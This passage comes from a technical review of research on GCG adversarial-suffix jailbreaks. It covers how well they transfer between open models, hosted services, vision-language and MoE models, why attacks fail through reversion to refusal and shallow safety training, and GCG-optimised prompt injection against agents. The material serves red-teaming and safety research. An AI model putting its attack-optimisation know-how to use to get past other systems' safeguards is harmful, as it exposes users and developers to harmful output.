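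These results suggest that discrete tokens are an obstacle to GCG, since some of the same language models, including Llama 2, are much harder to attack with a suffix than with an image. But the comparison exaggerates the obstacle. Schaeffer and colleagues note that building a vision-language model can unintentionally remove the language model's safety training, so the models they attacked may already have been less likely to refuse. An attacker can also adjust 786,432 values in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, but only 20 tokens in a typical suffix. A fairer test would compare a small image patch with a suffix, each optimised against the same vision-language model for the same target.

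The images rarely worked on other models. They failed to transfer even when the two models shared the same vision network or the same language model, and attacking eight models together did not help with models outside the group. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested pairs of nearly identical models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the replies were, and the directly attacked models reached about 87.5%.

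| How the second model differed | Score on the second model |
|---|---|
| Extra training data | 40% to 60%, up from about 15% |
| Connector trained separately first | no transfer |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | about 40%, compared with about 30% with no attack |

Images made by attacking eight near-copies of a model together worked well on that model, except when the target was the one with the separately trained connector. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suspect that how image information enters the language model matters for transfer.

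Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that image attacks transfer poorly because there are so many possible images. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, compared with roughly 10^1,900,000 possible images of the size they used. An image search can therefore find an image that exploits quirks of one model, while a suffix search has fewer ways to do so. This can't be the full explanation, because attacks on image classifiers have similar freedom and often transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable images are impossible, and their results cover open models and attack methods from 2024.

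### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention, and hybrid models combine the two. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024) studies the robustness of state-space models, but published GCG tests on state-space or hybrid language models appear to be rare or nonexistent. In principle, the attack should work on those that generate text from left to right, since they assign the affirmative target an exact probability and have gradients with respect to their input embeddings. The running summary might make those gradients better or worse at ranking token swaps, and it might also change how strongly a suffix affects the reply.

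## Tests of transfer between models and to hosted services

To use a suffix on a commercial chatbot, an attacker has to find it on an open model and hope that it transfers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of fine-tuned Llama models, often worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models too. These results led people to believe that suffixes transfer widely, which would mean that attacking many large systems takes fairly little computing power.

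Later tests support the narrower claim that suffixes often transfer to models with little safety training and to fine-tuned copies of the model they were optimized on, but rarely to models with extensive safety training or to recent hosted services.

### Tests on thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested the 2023 claim on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used three of the source combinations from the original work: Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna with both sizes of Guanaco. For each combination, they optimised three suffixes over 25 varied AdvBench requests. They then measured how much each suffix raised a target model's ASR on those requests, so compliance without the suffix did not count as evidence of transfer.

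The average gain was close to zero on all six models trained with preference optimisation, which uses judgements about which of two replies is better. These were two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Transfer to the other seven models was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B, Koala-7B and Guanaco-7B, but OpenChat-3.5 resisted them. Two other automated attacks that do not use GCG's search transferred just as inconsistently.

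Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original judge and number of steps. They got similar ASRs on Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B and both sizes of Vicuna. Of these models, only MPT had not been used in the search, so it is the only real case of transfer. The suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo but hardly at all on GPT-4. None transferred to Llama 2-7B, for which the 2023 paper reported no transfer results. The two papers therefore differ mostly because the later one tested more models with serious safety training.

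Suffixes did not transfer reliably within a family either. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2-7B failed on Llama 2-13B, and those optimised on the 13B model failed on the 7B model. The failure from 13B to 7B is weak evidence about transfer, however, because the 13B suffixes barely worked on the 13B model. Two of the three produced no harmful replies from that model, and the average gain on it was only 4 points.

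The clearest evidence about safety training comes from models that share Llama 2's architecture and original weights, so architecture can't explain the differences between them. Meade and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2-7B, which has no safety training, and fine-tuned it on replies from the official chat version. The fine-tuned model refused almost as reliably as the preference-optimised models on ordinary safety benchmarks. However, 100 steps of direct GCG search raised its ASR by at least 40 points, compared with zero for the official chat version. A second copy, fine-tuned on data that included a few hundred safety examples, was also much more vulnerable to suffixes from other models.

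It is less clear that preference optimisation protects a model. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on one dataset, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with a common form of preference optimisation, and found the two versions about equally easy to attack. The researchers suggest that the model or the dataset was too small for preference optimisation to work properly. But this is the study's only comparison that changes only the training method, so the official models' resistance may come from something else, such as more data or the extensive human testing that several of them went through.

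### The dispute over universality

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They ran GCG separately for each of 50 AdvBench requests, using one source model at a time, and tried every resulting suffix on all 50 requests and five models. Some suffixes were universal and transferable even though each search had used only one request and one model.

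| How the suffixes were used | Llama 2, on itself | Llama 3, on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Each suffix on its own request | 34% | 2% |
| The best single suffix on all 50 requests | 88% | 18% |

Transfer improved just as much. Using the best single suffix on every request, instead of using each suffix only on the request it was optimized for, raised the best transfer rate from 22% to 82% on Mistral-7B v0.2 and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna. In an earlier workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, the best of 50 suffixes optimized on Llama 2 reached 50% on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

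As in Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, a single suffix did better than suffixes found separately for each request. This could not happen on the source model if GCG always found the best possible suffix for a request. Huang and colleagues conclude that GCG's results are far from optimal and vary greatly from run to run. When they restarted the search with ten random seeds, the resulting suffixes differed widely in how universal they were. Some requests also consistently produced better suffixes than others.

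A much larger set of suffixes shows the same irregularity. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on Qwen2.5-3B and again on Llama 3.2-1B. Some suffixes failed on the request they were generated for but worked on others, and some requests succeeded with many suffixes. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) also found that some GCG suffixes are far more universal than others, and examined the model's attention to find out why.

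Much of the dispute arises from which suffixes each study reports. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of suffixes were broadly universal and transferable, and they report the best of 50. Meade and colleagues report the average of three. If 5% of suffixes transferred well, a set of three would include at least one of them about 14% of the time, and a set of 50 about 92% of the time. This is only a rough illustration because the two teams' searches were not identical, but both results could be right. Meade and colleagues claim that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, and they say explicitly that they do not rule out the existence of such suffixes.

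The choice of target model explains more of the difference. Huang and colleagues got their best transfer results on Mistral and Vicuna, which have little safety training. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, transfer improved but stayed fairly low even with the best suffix. This fits the near-zero gains Meade and colleagues measured on preference-optimised models.

The best-suffix figures are also somewhat higher than an attacker could expect. The tests on open models used the same 50 requests to choose the best suffix and to score it. The best suffix also depended on the target model, so finding it took 2,500 replies from that model.

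Transfer also depends on the source model. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which they consider the more strongly aligned model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. A search on such a model may have to find a stronger suffix to succeed. But this advantage seems limited, because Meade and colleagues searched on six preference-optimised models and found no consistent transfer to the others.

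### Reused suffixes that looked like a failed attack

Relying on transfer can produce a misleadingly low ASR for GCG. In *Jailbreak steering generalization*, posted on the Alignment Forum, Ball and Panickssery (2024) studied several kinds of jailbreak. A reader noticed that adversarial suffixes succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B, although the 2023 paper had reported over 95%. He asked whether the judge was stricter, and guessed that the model usually produced the affirmative target and then went back to refusing.

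Panickssery's simpler explanation was that the authors had reused existing suffixes without optimising them again for the model or the requests, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim". They then ran GCG separately for each request, and the new results looked consistent with those of other effective jailbreaks.

Vicuna is one of the easiest models to attack with GCG, so the 3% shows that weak safety training does not guarantee transfer. It also means that a low figure labelled "GCG" or "adversarial suffix" in a comparison of attacks may come from old strings that nobody optimised for the models tested. A reader who mistook such a figure for a white-box result would wrongly conclude that the model resists a search that was never run on it.

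### From open MoE models to hosted services

Fei and colleagues ran the transfer tests most relevant to MoE models. For each of their six open MoE models, they sent the GCG strings to a hosted model from the same developer and tried the same three prompting methods on it. The table shows their StrongREJECT results.

| Model used for the search | GCG on that model | Hosted model | GCG strings on the hosted model | Prompting methods on the hosted model |
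|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 1.7% to 11.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | Qwen-Plus | 0.0% | 1.7% to 3.3% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 46.7% | Phi-4 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 3.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.0% | Mistral Large | 0.0% | 75.0% to 93.3% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 63.3% | Qwen-Turbo | 1.7% | 21.7% to 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 53.3% | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7% | 20.0% to 83.3% |

With a test set of probably 60 requests, 1.7% is a single request. On AdvBench, the GCG strings scored 0.0% on all six services.

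GCG never succeeded on GPT-OSS or Qwen3, so there were no working strings to transfer, and the zeros for GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus are not evidence of failed transfer. GCG found only a few working strings on Mixtral. The useful results are for Phi-3.5, Qwen1.5 and DeepSeek-MoE. GCG succeeded on roughly half or more of the requests to these models, but the same strings worked on at most one request on the hosted model.

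The strings may even have made Mistral Large safer. It complied with 6.0% of AdvBench requests and 6.7% of StrongREJECT requests without an attack, and with none when they included a GCG string. The difference is only about seven requests. Gibberish might make a request look suspicious or make it harder to follow.

Fei and colleagues call all six services MoE models, but they list architectures only for the open models. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3 have published them as MoE models. Alibaba described the Qwen2.5 versions of Plus and Turbo as MoE, but those names have covered several versions. OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4o mini, and Phi-4 is a dense model with 14 billion parameters. So only two of the six tests clearly measure transfer from one MoE model to another, and in one of those, GCG had rarely worked on the source model, Mixtral.

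The same strings did much better on fine-tuned copies of the source models. Fei and colleagues tested these on AdvBench.

| Source model | What the copy was fine-tuned for | GCG on the source | GCG strings on the copy | Copy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Italian | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Coding | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Mathematics | 44% | 32% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Human preferences | 18% | 18% | 6% |
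| Qwen1.5-MoE | General knowledge | 76% | 74% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | Mathematics | 48% | 46% | 10% |
| Average | | 31% | 29% | 8% |

The average ASR was only 2 points lower on the fine-tuned copies than on the source models. The Qwen1.5 result overstates transfer because fine-tuning had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the copy complied with 32% of requests without any adversarial string. Without Qwen1.5, the averages are 22% on the sources and 20% on the copies, so the conclusion stays the same. If a company fine-tunes an open model and offers it as a service, many of the strings that work on the original will probably work on the company's version too.

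The strings seem to survive fine-tuning better than Schaeffer and colleagues' adversarial images did, though the two studies used different measures.

Fei and colleagues suggest that GCG strings fail on the hosted models because the search fits them to the combined output of all the active experts, which is specific to one model. Their own attack, which also targets the router, transferred somewhat more often. But suffixes also fail to transfer between dense models, so the failures need not be due to the experts. In tests described in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's testers generated GCG suffixes on phi-3-medium, a dense model, and the suffixes did not transfer to Phi-4. Phi-4 also resisted strings from an MoE model in the Phi family.

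### Other tests on hosted models

Most other published figures for hosted models are baselines in papers about new attacks. Huang and colleagues took the best GCG suffix found on Llama 3 and tested it on 50 new AdvBench requests. The baseline in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) is GCG-Transfer, which Mazeika and colleagues define as a search for one suffix over several requests and models at once.

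| Hosted model | Study | ASR with GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Huang and colleagues | 20% |
| GPT-4 | Huang and colleagues | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Huang and colleagues | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Huang and colleagues | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | 0% |

When Huang and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of their 50 suffixes worked, the ASR on GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20% to 70%, but on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini it stayed at 2%. The low results on GPT-4o were therefore not due to a single unlucky suffix. On o3-mini, a model that reasons before it replies, the ASR was 0%.

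The choice of Llama 3 as the source is a more serious problem, since GCG rarely works on it. Huang and colleagues' suffixes succeeded on 2% of their own requests, so most of those that failed on GPT-4o had also failed on Llama 3. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, reports GCG success rates of 5% on Llama 3-8B and 77% on Mistral. *SALSA* (2026) reports that an earlier suffix generator's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which models had supplied its training suffixes.

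GPT-4.1's 31.3% is high for a newer model, but the suffix added only 15 points, since the model complied with 16.3% of the requests when asked directly. On GPT-5, the suffix attack scored 0%, as did direct requests and all the other existing attacks in the comparison, including two that use a language model to rewrite the request. This suggests that GPT-5 resists known attacks in general rather than suffixes in particular. It is not immune, because the paper's new attack succeeded on some requests.

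Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested transfer for a related attack, indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. They used GCG to optimise tokens on both sides of the hidden instruction, and judged success by the agent's actions, such as whether it had sent a message.

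GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, but strings optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. A prompt injection attack in which a language model writes and revises the hidden text succeeded on GPT-5 about 5% of the time. This task differs from a jailbreak because the agent needs to recognise that an instruction comes from an untrusted source, and the instruction may be as harmless as sending a greeting. Training against prompt injection could therefore protect a model in this task without making it better at refusing harmful requests.

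### Weights, safety training and filters

An adversarial suffix that works on one model can fail on another because the second model has different weights or stronger safety training, or because the service hosting it uses a filter. In most tests on hosted models, the tester can't determine which of these caused the failure, because they see only that the reply was harmless.

Different weights can be enough to stop transfer, because GCG tunes a string to one network's response to particular tokens, and another network may respond differently. The target may also receive different tokens, since the attacker sends text and each model splits it with its own tokenizer. The results on fine-tuned copies support this explanation, because the copies start from the source's weights and most of the attack's success carries over.

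Safety training affects how well suffixes transfer, even between models that start from the same weights. In Meade and colleagues' study of models fine-tuned from Llama 2-7B, suffixes optimized on other models worked much better on the lightly fine-tuned version than on the official chat version. Safety training also changes the weights, but much less than training a new model from scratch does.

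Filters are the hardest of the three to assess from outside. Huang and colleagues noticed that the o1 service rejected some of their prompts before they reached the model, probably because of an input filter. They expect their ASRs would have been higher without it. Meade and colleagues kept hosted models out of their main analysis for this reason. A company can add a filter or a hidden system prompt, or train against known suffixes, without telling anyone.

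Fei and colleagues' prompting results help narrow down why the GCG strings failed on some services. On Mistral Large, prompts in ordinary language succeeded on 75% to 93% of StrongREJECT requests, and on DeepSeek-V3 one of the three methods succeeded on 83%. Neither service can have had an effective filter on harmful replies, and neither model refuses reliably. The GCG strings probably failed there because the models' weights differ from the source model's, although a filter that rejects gibberish would have the same effect. On GPT-4o mini, Qwen-Plus and Phi-4, the ordinary-language prompts also mostly failed, so stronger safety training or a filter could explain the GCG failures as well as different weights could.

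A researcher could easily remove some of this uncertainty by running the same strings on downloaded copies of Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, outside any hosted service. If the strings failed there too, a filter could not be the reason. Testing whether a router makes transfer harder would require a dense model and an MoE model with the same safety training, and a set of strings that had all worked on a third model.

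## Experiments on why attacks fail

When a suffix fails, researchers who have the model's weights can check whether the search lowered the loss, whether the model wrote the affirmative target, and what it wrote next. They have blamed GCG's failures on replies that agree and then decline, on conflicting gradients and, in MoE models, on the router's all-or-nothing selection of experts. Several teams, working mostly with dense models, have measured how often replies agree and then fail to answer. There is much less evidence that conflicting gradients or routing make attacks fail.

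### Replies that agree and then decline

In reversion to refusal, a model starts to comply with an attack and then refuses. Suppose a cookery site trains its assistant to decline requests for recipes that contain peanuts. A user asks for peanut biscuits and adds an adversarial suffix. The assistant replies, "Sure, here is a recipe for peanut biscuits. I'm sorry, but I can't share recipes that contain peanuts." GCG's loss covers only the first sentence, so the search has succeeded by that measure, but the user still has no recipe.

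A model under attack can start to comply and then refuse. *EnJa* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) calls this the "regret phenomenon" and says that GCG is prone to it. In the paper's example, a model writes out the whole target and then gives a standard refusal. The researchers judge replies of up to 256 tokens, partly because some of these refusals come in the second half.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) used GCG to attack four dense models with 50 AdvBench requests and counted three kinds of failure: direct refusals, incomplete replies and unfaithful replies. An incomplete reply may stop right after the target. An unfaithful reply is off-topic, vague or unrealistic. For example, one sarcastically answered a question about a bomb with gardening advice. A language model with strict instructions scored the replies, and the table shows averages over four runs.

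| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3-8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The success rates are similar, but attacks on the two models fail in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused from the start, while Gemma 2 rarely did and instead gave replies useless to an attacker. Zhu and colleagues describe this as self-correction. Their categories don't separate replies that turn into an explicit refusal from those that are merely poor, so the 67.8% figure doesn't measure how often the model reverts to refusing. An unfaithful reply might come from safety training, a lack of knowledge, or a suffix that garbles the request.

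Zhu and colleagues conclude that GCG's objective is misspecified. Many harmless replies also begin with the affirmative target, so a search can make the target almost certain without making a harmful answer likely. In their runs, suffixes with a lower final loss produced fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

The next experiment replaced GCG's search with prefilling, which means writing the target into the model's reply and letting the model continue. The direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. Even a perfect search for this target would therefore have helped little on these models. Unlike prefilled text, a suffix stays in the prompt and can affect the rest of the reply, but the suffixes with the lowest loss also failed most of the time.

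Lengthening the suffix had the effect expected from this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues doubled it from 20 to 40 tokens, success on Llama 2 rose from 13.0% to 26.1%, because most of its failures were refusals at the start. On Gemma 2, where most failures came after the opening, success fell from 11.2% to 9.5%. Changing the target to suit each model raised success on all four models with the same search algorithm. Some of that gain came from using openings the models were already more likely to write, so the standard target also makes the search harder.

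In *AttnGCG*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) provide a rougher measure that covers more models, including one MoE model. They ran ordinary GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, checked the first few tokens of each reply for refusal phrases, and had GPT-4 judge whether the reply met the request. The difference between the two success rates shows roughly how often an attack avoided an early refusal but still failed to get what it requested.

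| Model | No refusal phrase at the start | Success according to GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 51% | 48% | 3 points |
| Llama 2-13B | 47% | 47% | 0 points |
| Llama 3-8B | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Gemma-2B | 93% | 73% | 20 points |
| Gemma-7B | 90% | 63% | 27 points |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Mixtral 8x7B (MoE) | 93% | 83% | 10 points |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to delayed refusals and incomplete replies. Mixtral's 10-point difference is well within the range for dense models, so late failure is not unique to MoE models.

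Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 replies by hand and found that GCG succeeded about 10% of the time on Gemma 2, while existing judges gave rates as high as nearly 40%. The judges did not mistake direct refusals for successes. A model that agrees and then fails to answer can therefore look much easier to attack than it is.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the newer models they tested (Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all from 2024) correct themselves more often because developers may have trained them on the standard target. The difference may depend as much on the developer as on the model's age. Nearly half of the attacks on the two Llama models still ended in a direct refusal, while first-generation Gemma, released before Llama 3, already had the largest differences in Wang and colleagues' test. For MoE models released between 2023 and 2025, Xu and Belguith report that GCG often got the model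 to begin with the target opening, but the model then refused. They don't count these cases.

### How shallow training can produce late refusals

Reversion seems to contradict a common explanation of why suffix attacks work. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If it changed only those tokens, we would not expect a model that had been pushed past them to go back to refusing.

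They compared the chat versions of Llama 2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions. They gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at every token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Here p is the chat model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. If training moves their probabilities from 10% and 90% to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 1.76. If it moves them from 50% each to 55% and 45%, the divergence is 0.005. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

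Changing only the first words of a model's replies can make it look safe. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base version begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that instructions don't follow such an apology.

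Training also does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example replies don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where a model gets rewards for its own replies, a model that always refuses at once never gets a penalty for what it would have written after a harmful opening. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that common training methods penalise large departures from the original model, which favours changing only a few tokens.

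Most of the change is shallow, but some of it lies deeper in the reply. Qi and colleagues prefilled replies from the chat version of Llama 2 with the beginnings of harmful answers. The attack success rate was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. The rate rose steeply and then levelled off, and 43% of replies were still harmless after forty harmful tokens. Some of these may not have been refusals, since the base model also gave harmless replies to 31.4% of requests with nothing prefilled.

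A small remaining tendency to refuse can matter over a long reply. If a model has a 2% chance of turning to a refusal at the end of each sentence, it will do so in 45% of 30-sentence replies, although its predictions at any one point hardly differ from the base model's. This applies to a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities. A model that always picks the most probable token turns to a refusal only if one becomes the most likely continuation at some point, which can happen in particular replies even when the average divergence from the base model is low.

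*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports similar evidence from models' internal activations, where information about whether a reply is harmful persists for as long as the model is writing. This information is hard to find in the activations of the reply's own tokens, but easy to read when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model may therefore carry the information throughout the reply but have learned to act on it mainly at the start.

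The affirmative target may also be a weak way to get the model past the start of its response. The target announces an answer but contains none of it, so the model still has to begin the actual reply afterward. That point may be similar enough to the usual start of a response that the model refuses there, though this is a conjecture. By contrast, the text Qi and colleagues prefilled was already part of a harmful answer.

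Xu and Belguith cite the same paper by Qi and colleagues for two conflicting claims, that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply and that it operates throughout the reply. The measurements support the first claim. Qi and colleagues proposed deeper training as a remedy, and GCG succeeded less often on a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained in this way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the safety training of current models shallow, but it relies on Qi and colleagues' work for this, which measured only models from 2023 and 2024.

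### Gradient conflict

Xu and Belguith also attribute failed attacks to gradient conflict. They write that forcing an MoE model to produce the affirmative target causes severe conflicts, which destabilise the routing and lead to nonsensical output.

It is unclear which gradients would conflict. A conflict requires at least two objectives, and GCG has only one loss for each request. Safety training ends before the attack, so it contributes no gradient of its own and affects the search only by making the affirmative target less likely. The 16 requests that share a universal suffix could conflict with one another, but then the cause would be the universal search, not the affirmative target or the router.

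Xu and Belguith don't report the cosines between any gradients. They measure changes in routing for their own attack but not for GCG, so their results don't show that GCG destabilised the router either. Neither of the two earlier papers they cite for the claim supports it.

*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) examines which suffix tokens GCG replaces. In GCG's linear estimate, a positive gradient entry for the current token means the loss would fall if that token had less weight, so the token is worth replacing. GCG does not use this information and chooses positions at random. Over 1,000 steps, Li, Hao and colleagues found that the swaps with the lowest loss usually replaced tokens with positive entries, and they concluded that GCG wastes effort on the other positions.

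That finding concerns one gradient and the choice of position, so it would hold even with a single request, whose gradient has nothing to conflict with. The four models that Li, Hao and colleagues attacked directly are also all dense: Vicuna-7B, Llama 2-7B, Guanaco-7B and Mistral-7B.

In *AttnGCG*, Wang and colleagues measured how much attention the last layer gave to the system prompt, the request and the suffix while the model produced the target. On Llama 2-7B, attention to the suffix rose during the search along with the success rate, while attention to the system prompt and the request generally fell. Both trends could simply reflect an improving suffix, and neither is evidence about the angle between two gradients.

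The requests may still conflict when a single suffix is optimized for all of them. Such conflict could explain why universal GCG did worse than individual GCG on nearly every dense model in HarmBench, but so could overfitting the suffix to those requests.

### Discrete routing

The gradient leaves out the effect of bringing in a different expert, so routing could in principle make GCG's proposals worse. The best evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from *AttnGCG*, in whose tests GCG succeeded on 83% of requests to Mixtral, a higher rate than any GCG result in either of the 2026 papers on MoE models. Xu and Belguith nevertheless cite *AttnGCG* to explain why GCG fails on MoE models.

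Wang and colleagues also ran the same tests on Mistral-7B, a dense model from the same developer, which provides a comparison that the 2026 papers lack.

| Test | Judge | Mistral-7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search per request | Refusal phrases | 95% | 93% |
| One search per request | GPT-4 | 94% | 83% |
| Universal suffix, on 100 new requests | Refusal phrases | 100% | 94% |
| Universal suffix, on 100 new requests | GPT-4 | 96% | 85% |

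When the results for these two models came from different papers, the MoE model's success rate was at least 50 points lower. In a single study, the gap was 11 points when GPT-4 judged the replies. With one search per request, it was only 2 points when the judge looked for refusals at the start of the reply. GCG got past the initial refusal almost as often on the MoE model, which has a router, as on the other, which doesn't. Most of the gap arose later in the reply, which GCG's loss doesn't cover in either model.

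This result is good evidence that routing doesn't stop GCG on Mixtral, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Neither model has strong safety training, so even a search with poor gradients might succeed, much as AutoPrompt did on Vicuna. The result may not apply to a model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has many more experts and refuses much more firmly. It also doesn't explain why the published success rates for GCG on Mixtral now range from 10% to 83%.

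Xu and Belguith's own attack, which acts directly on the router's scores, succeeded far more often than GCG on average. Much of this advantage depended on a penalty for refusal words in the first five tokens of the reply. Without that penalty, the attack averaged 29.1%, compared with GCG's 21.9%, though GCG ran for more steps. The comparison is therefore limited evidence that GCG fails because it can't control the router.

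### Loss and success over 500 steps

Xu and Belguith recorded GCG's loss and success rate during the search, averaged over their seven MoE models. The loss is given as a percentage of its starting value.

| Step | Loss relative to the start | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 7.2% |
| 50 | 62.4% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 41.7% | 8.1% |
| 200 | 35.3% | 11.4% |
| 300 | 29.1% | 14.5% |
| 400 | 16.8% | 18.2% |
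| 500 | 4.5% | 21.9% |

The GCG search largely succeeded in minimizing the loss, reducing it by more than 95%, but the attack success rate rose by less than 15 percentage points. In the first 100 steps, the loss fell by more than half while the success rate barely changed. If routing or conflicting gradients had stopped the search from working, the loss should have stayed high.

Xu and Belguith take the loss curve as evidence of a misaligned objective. This fits poorly with their other claim, that routing makes the optimisation unstable and ineffective, because the loss must have fallen even on the models where GCG did worst. If 4.5% is a simple average of seven relative losses, none of them can be above 31.5%. The loss on Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore fell by at least two-thirds, although GCG never succeeded on that model.

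The same pattern appears in dense models, which have no router. On the four that Zhu and colleagues attacked, a lower loss changed the type of failure more than the number of failures. A poor objective, rather than architecture, could therefore explain much of GCG's weakness on MoE models.

Still, the curve leaves room for other explanations, partly because it shows the loss relative to its starting value. If the total loss started at 10, then 4.5% of it is 0.45, and the target has a probability of 64%. If it started at 40, the final loss is 1.8 and the probability is only 17%. The final loss guarantees that a model choosing its most probable tokens writes the target only if the starting loss was below about 15.4. An average over several models or requests could also hide some with a much higher loss.

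Even a fairly low loss can leave the first token unlikely. If the remaining loss is 1.0 and all of it comes from the word "Sure", that word has a probability of 37%, and a model that gives "I" a probability of 50% will probably begin "I cannot". Zhu and colleagues note that Liao and Sun had found such failures, which differ from those in which the model writes the target but the attack still fails. A longer search might fix the first token, and the success rate on the MoE models was still rising when GCG stopped.

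The loss and the success rate may also be based on different requests, since the search used 16 and the test used 313. A suffix could fail to generalise, making the target likely for the 16 requests but doing little for the others. Wang and colleagues found only a small drop between search requests and new ones, from 86.3% to 80.3% on average, but their searches used 25 requests and mostly older models.

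Finally, routing might slow the search without stopping it. The average loss was still 29.1% of its starting value after 300 steps, but we can't tell whether that is slow without a dense model for comparison.

### Measurements that would separate the causes

The explanations predict different losses and replies, so a study could tell them apart by recording both for each request.

| Cause of failure | Loss at the end of the search | Typical failed reply | Further check |
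|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion or a poor target | Low | The target, then a refusal or a useless answer | Prefilling the target does little better than the suffix |
| Poor generalisation | Low on search requests, high on new ones | Refusal from the start | The suffix works on the search requests |
| Conflict between requests | High for a universal suffix, lower for separate searches | Refusal from the start | The requests' gradients have negative cosines |
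| Discrete routing | High even for a single request | Refusal from the start | A matched dense model reaches a lower loss, and the estimates are worst for swaps that change the experts |

The study would need a matched pair of dense and MoE models and several searches, each from a different starting text. It should report the absolute loss separately for the first token and the rest of the target. People should label the failed replies, because automatic judges are least reliable on replies that agree to the request but then fail to fulfill it. Several causes may act at once, so the study should estimate the share of failures that each accounts for.

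Prefilling needs no search, so it is the easiest experiment to run first. For example, a researcher could insert the affirmative target at the start of Qwen3-30B-A3B's response and see what the model writes next. If the model still refuses, a better gradient would not have made GCG succeed with that target. If it answers, GCG's 0% success rate more likely means that the search never made the target probable enough, or that the suffix did not transfer to new requests.

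## What a suffix changes inside the model

The experiments so far measure the loss a suffix reaches and the reply it produces. Interpretability studies instead examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at every layer as it produces a reply.

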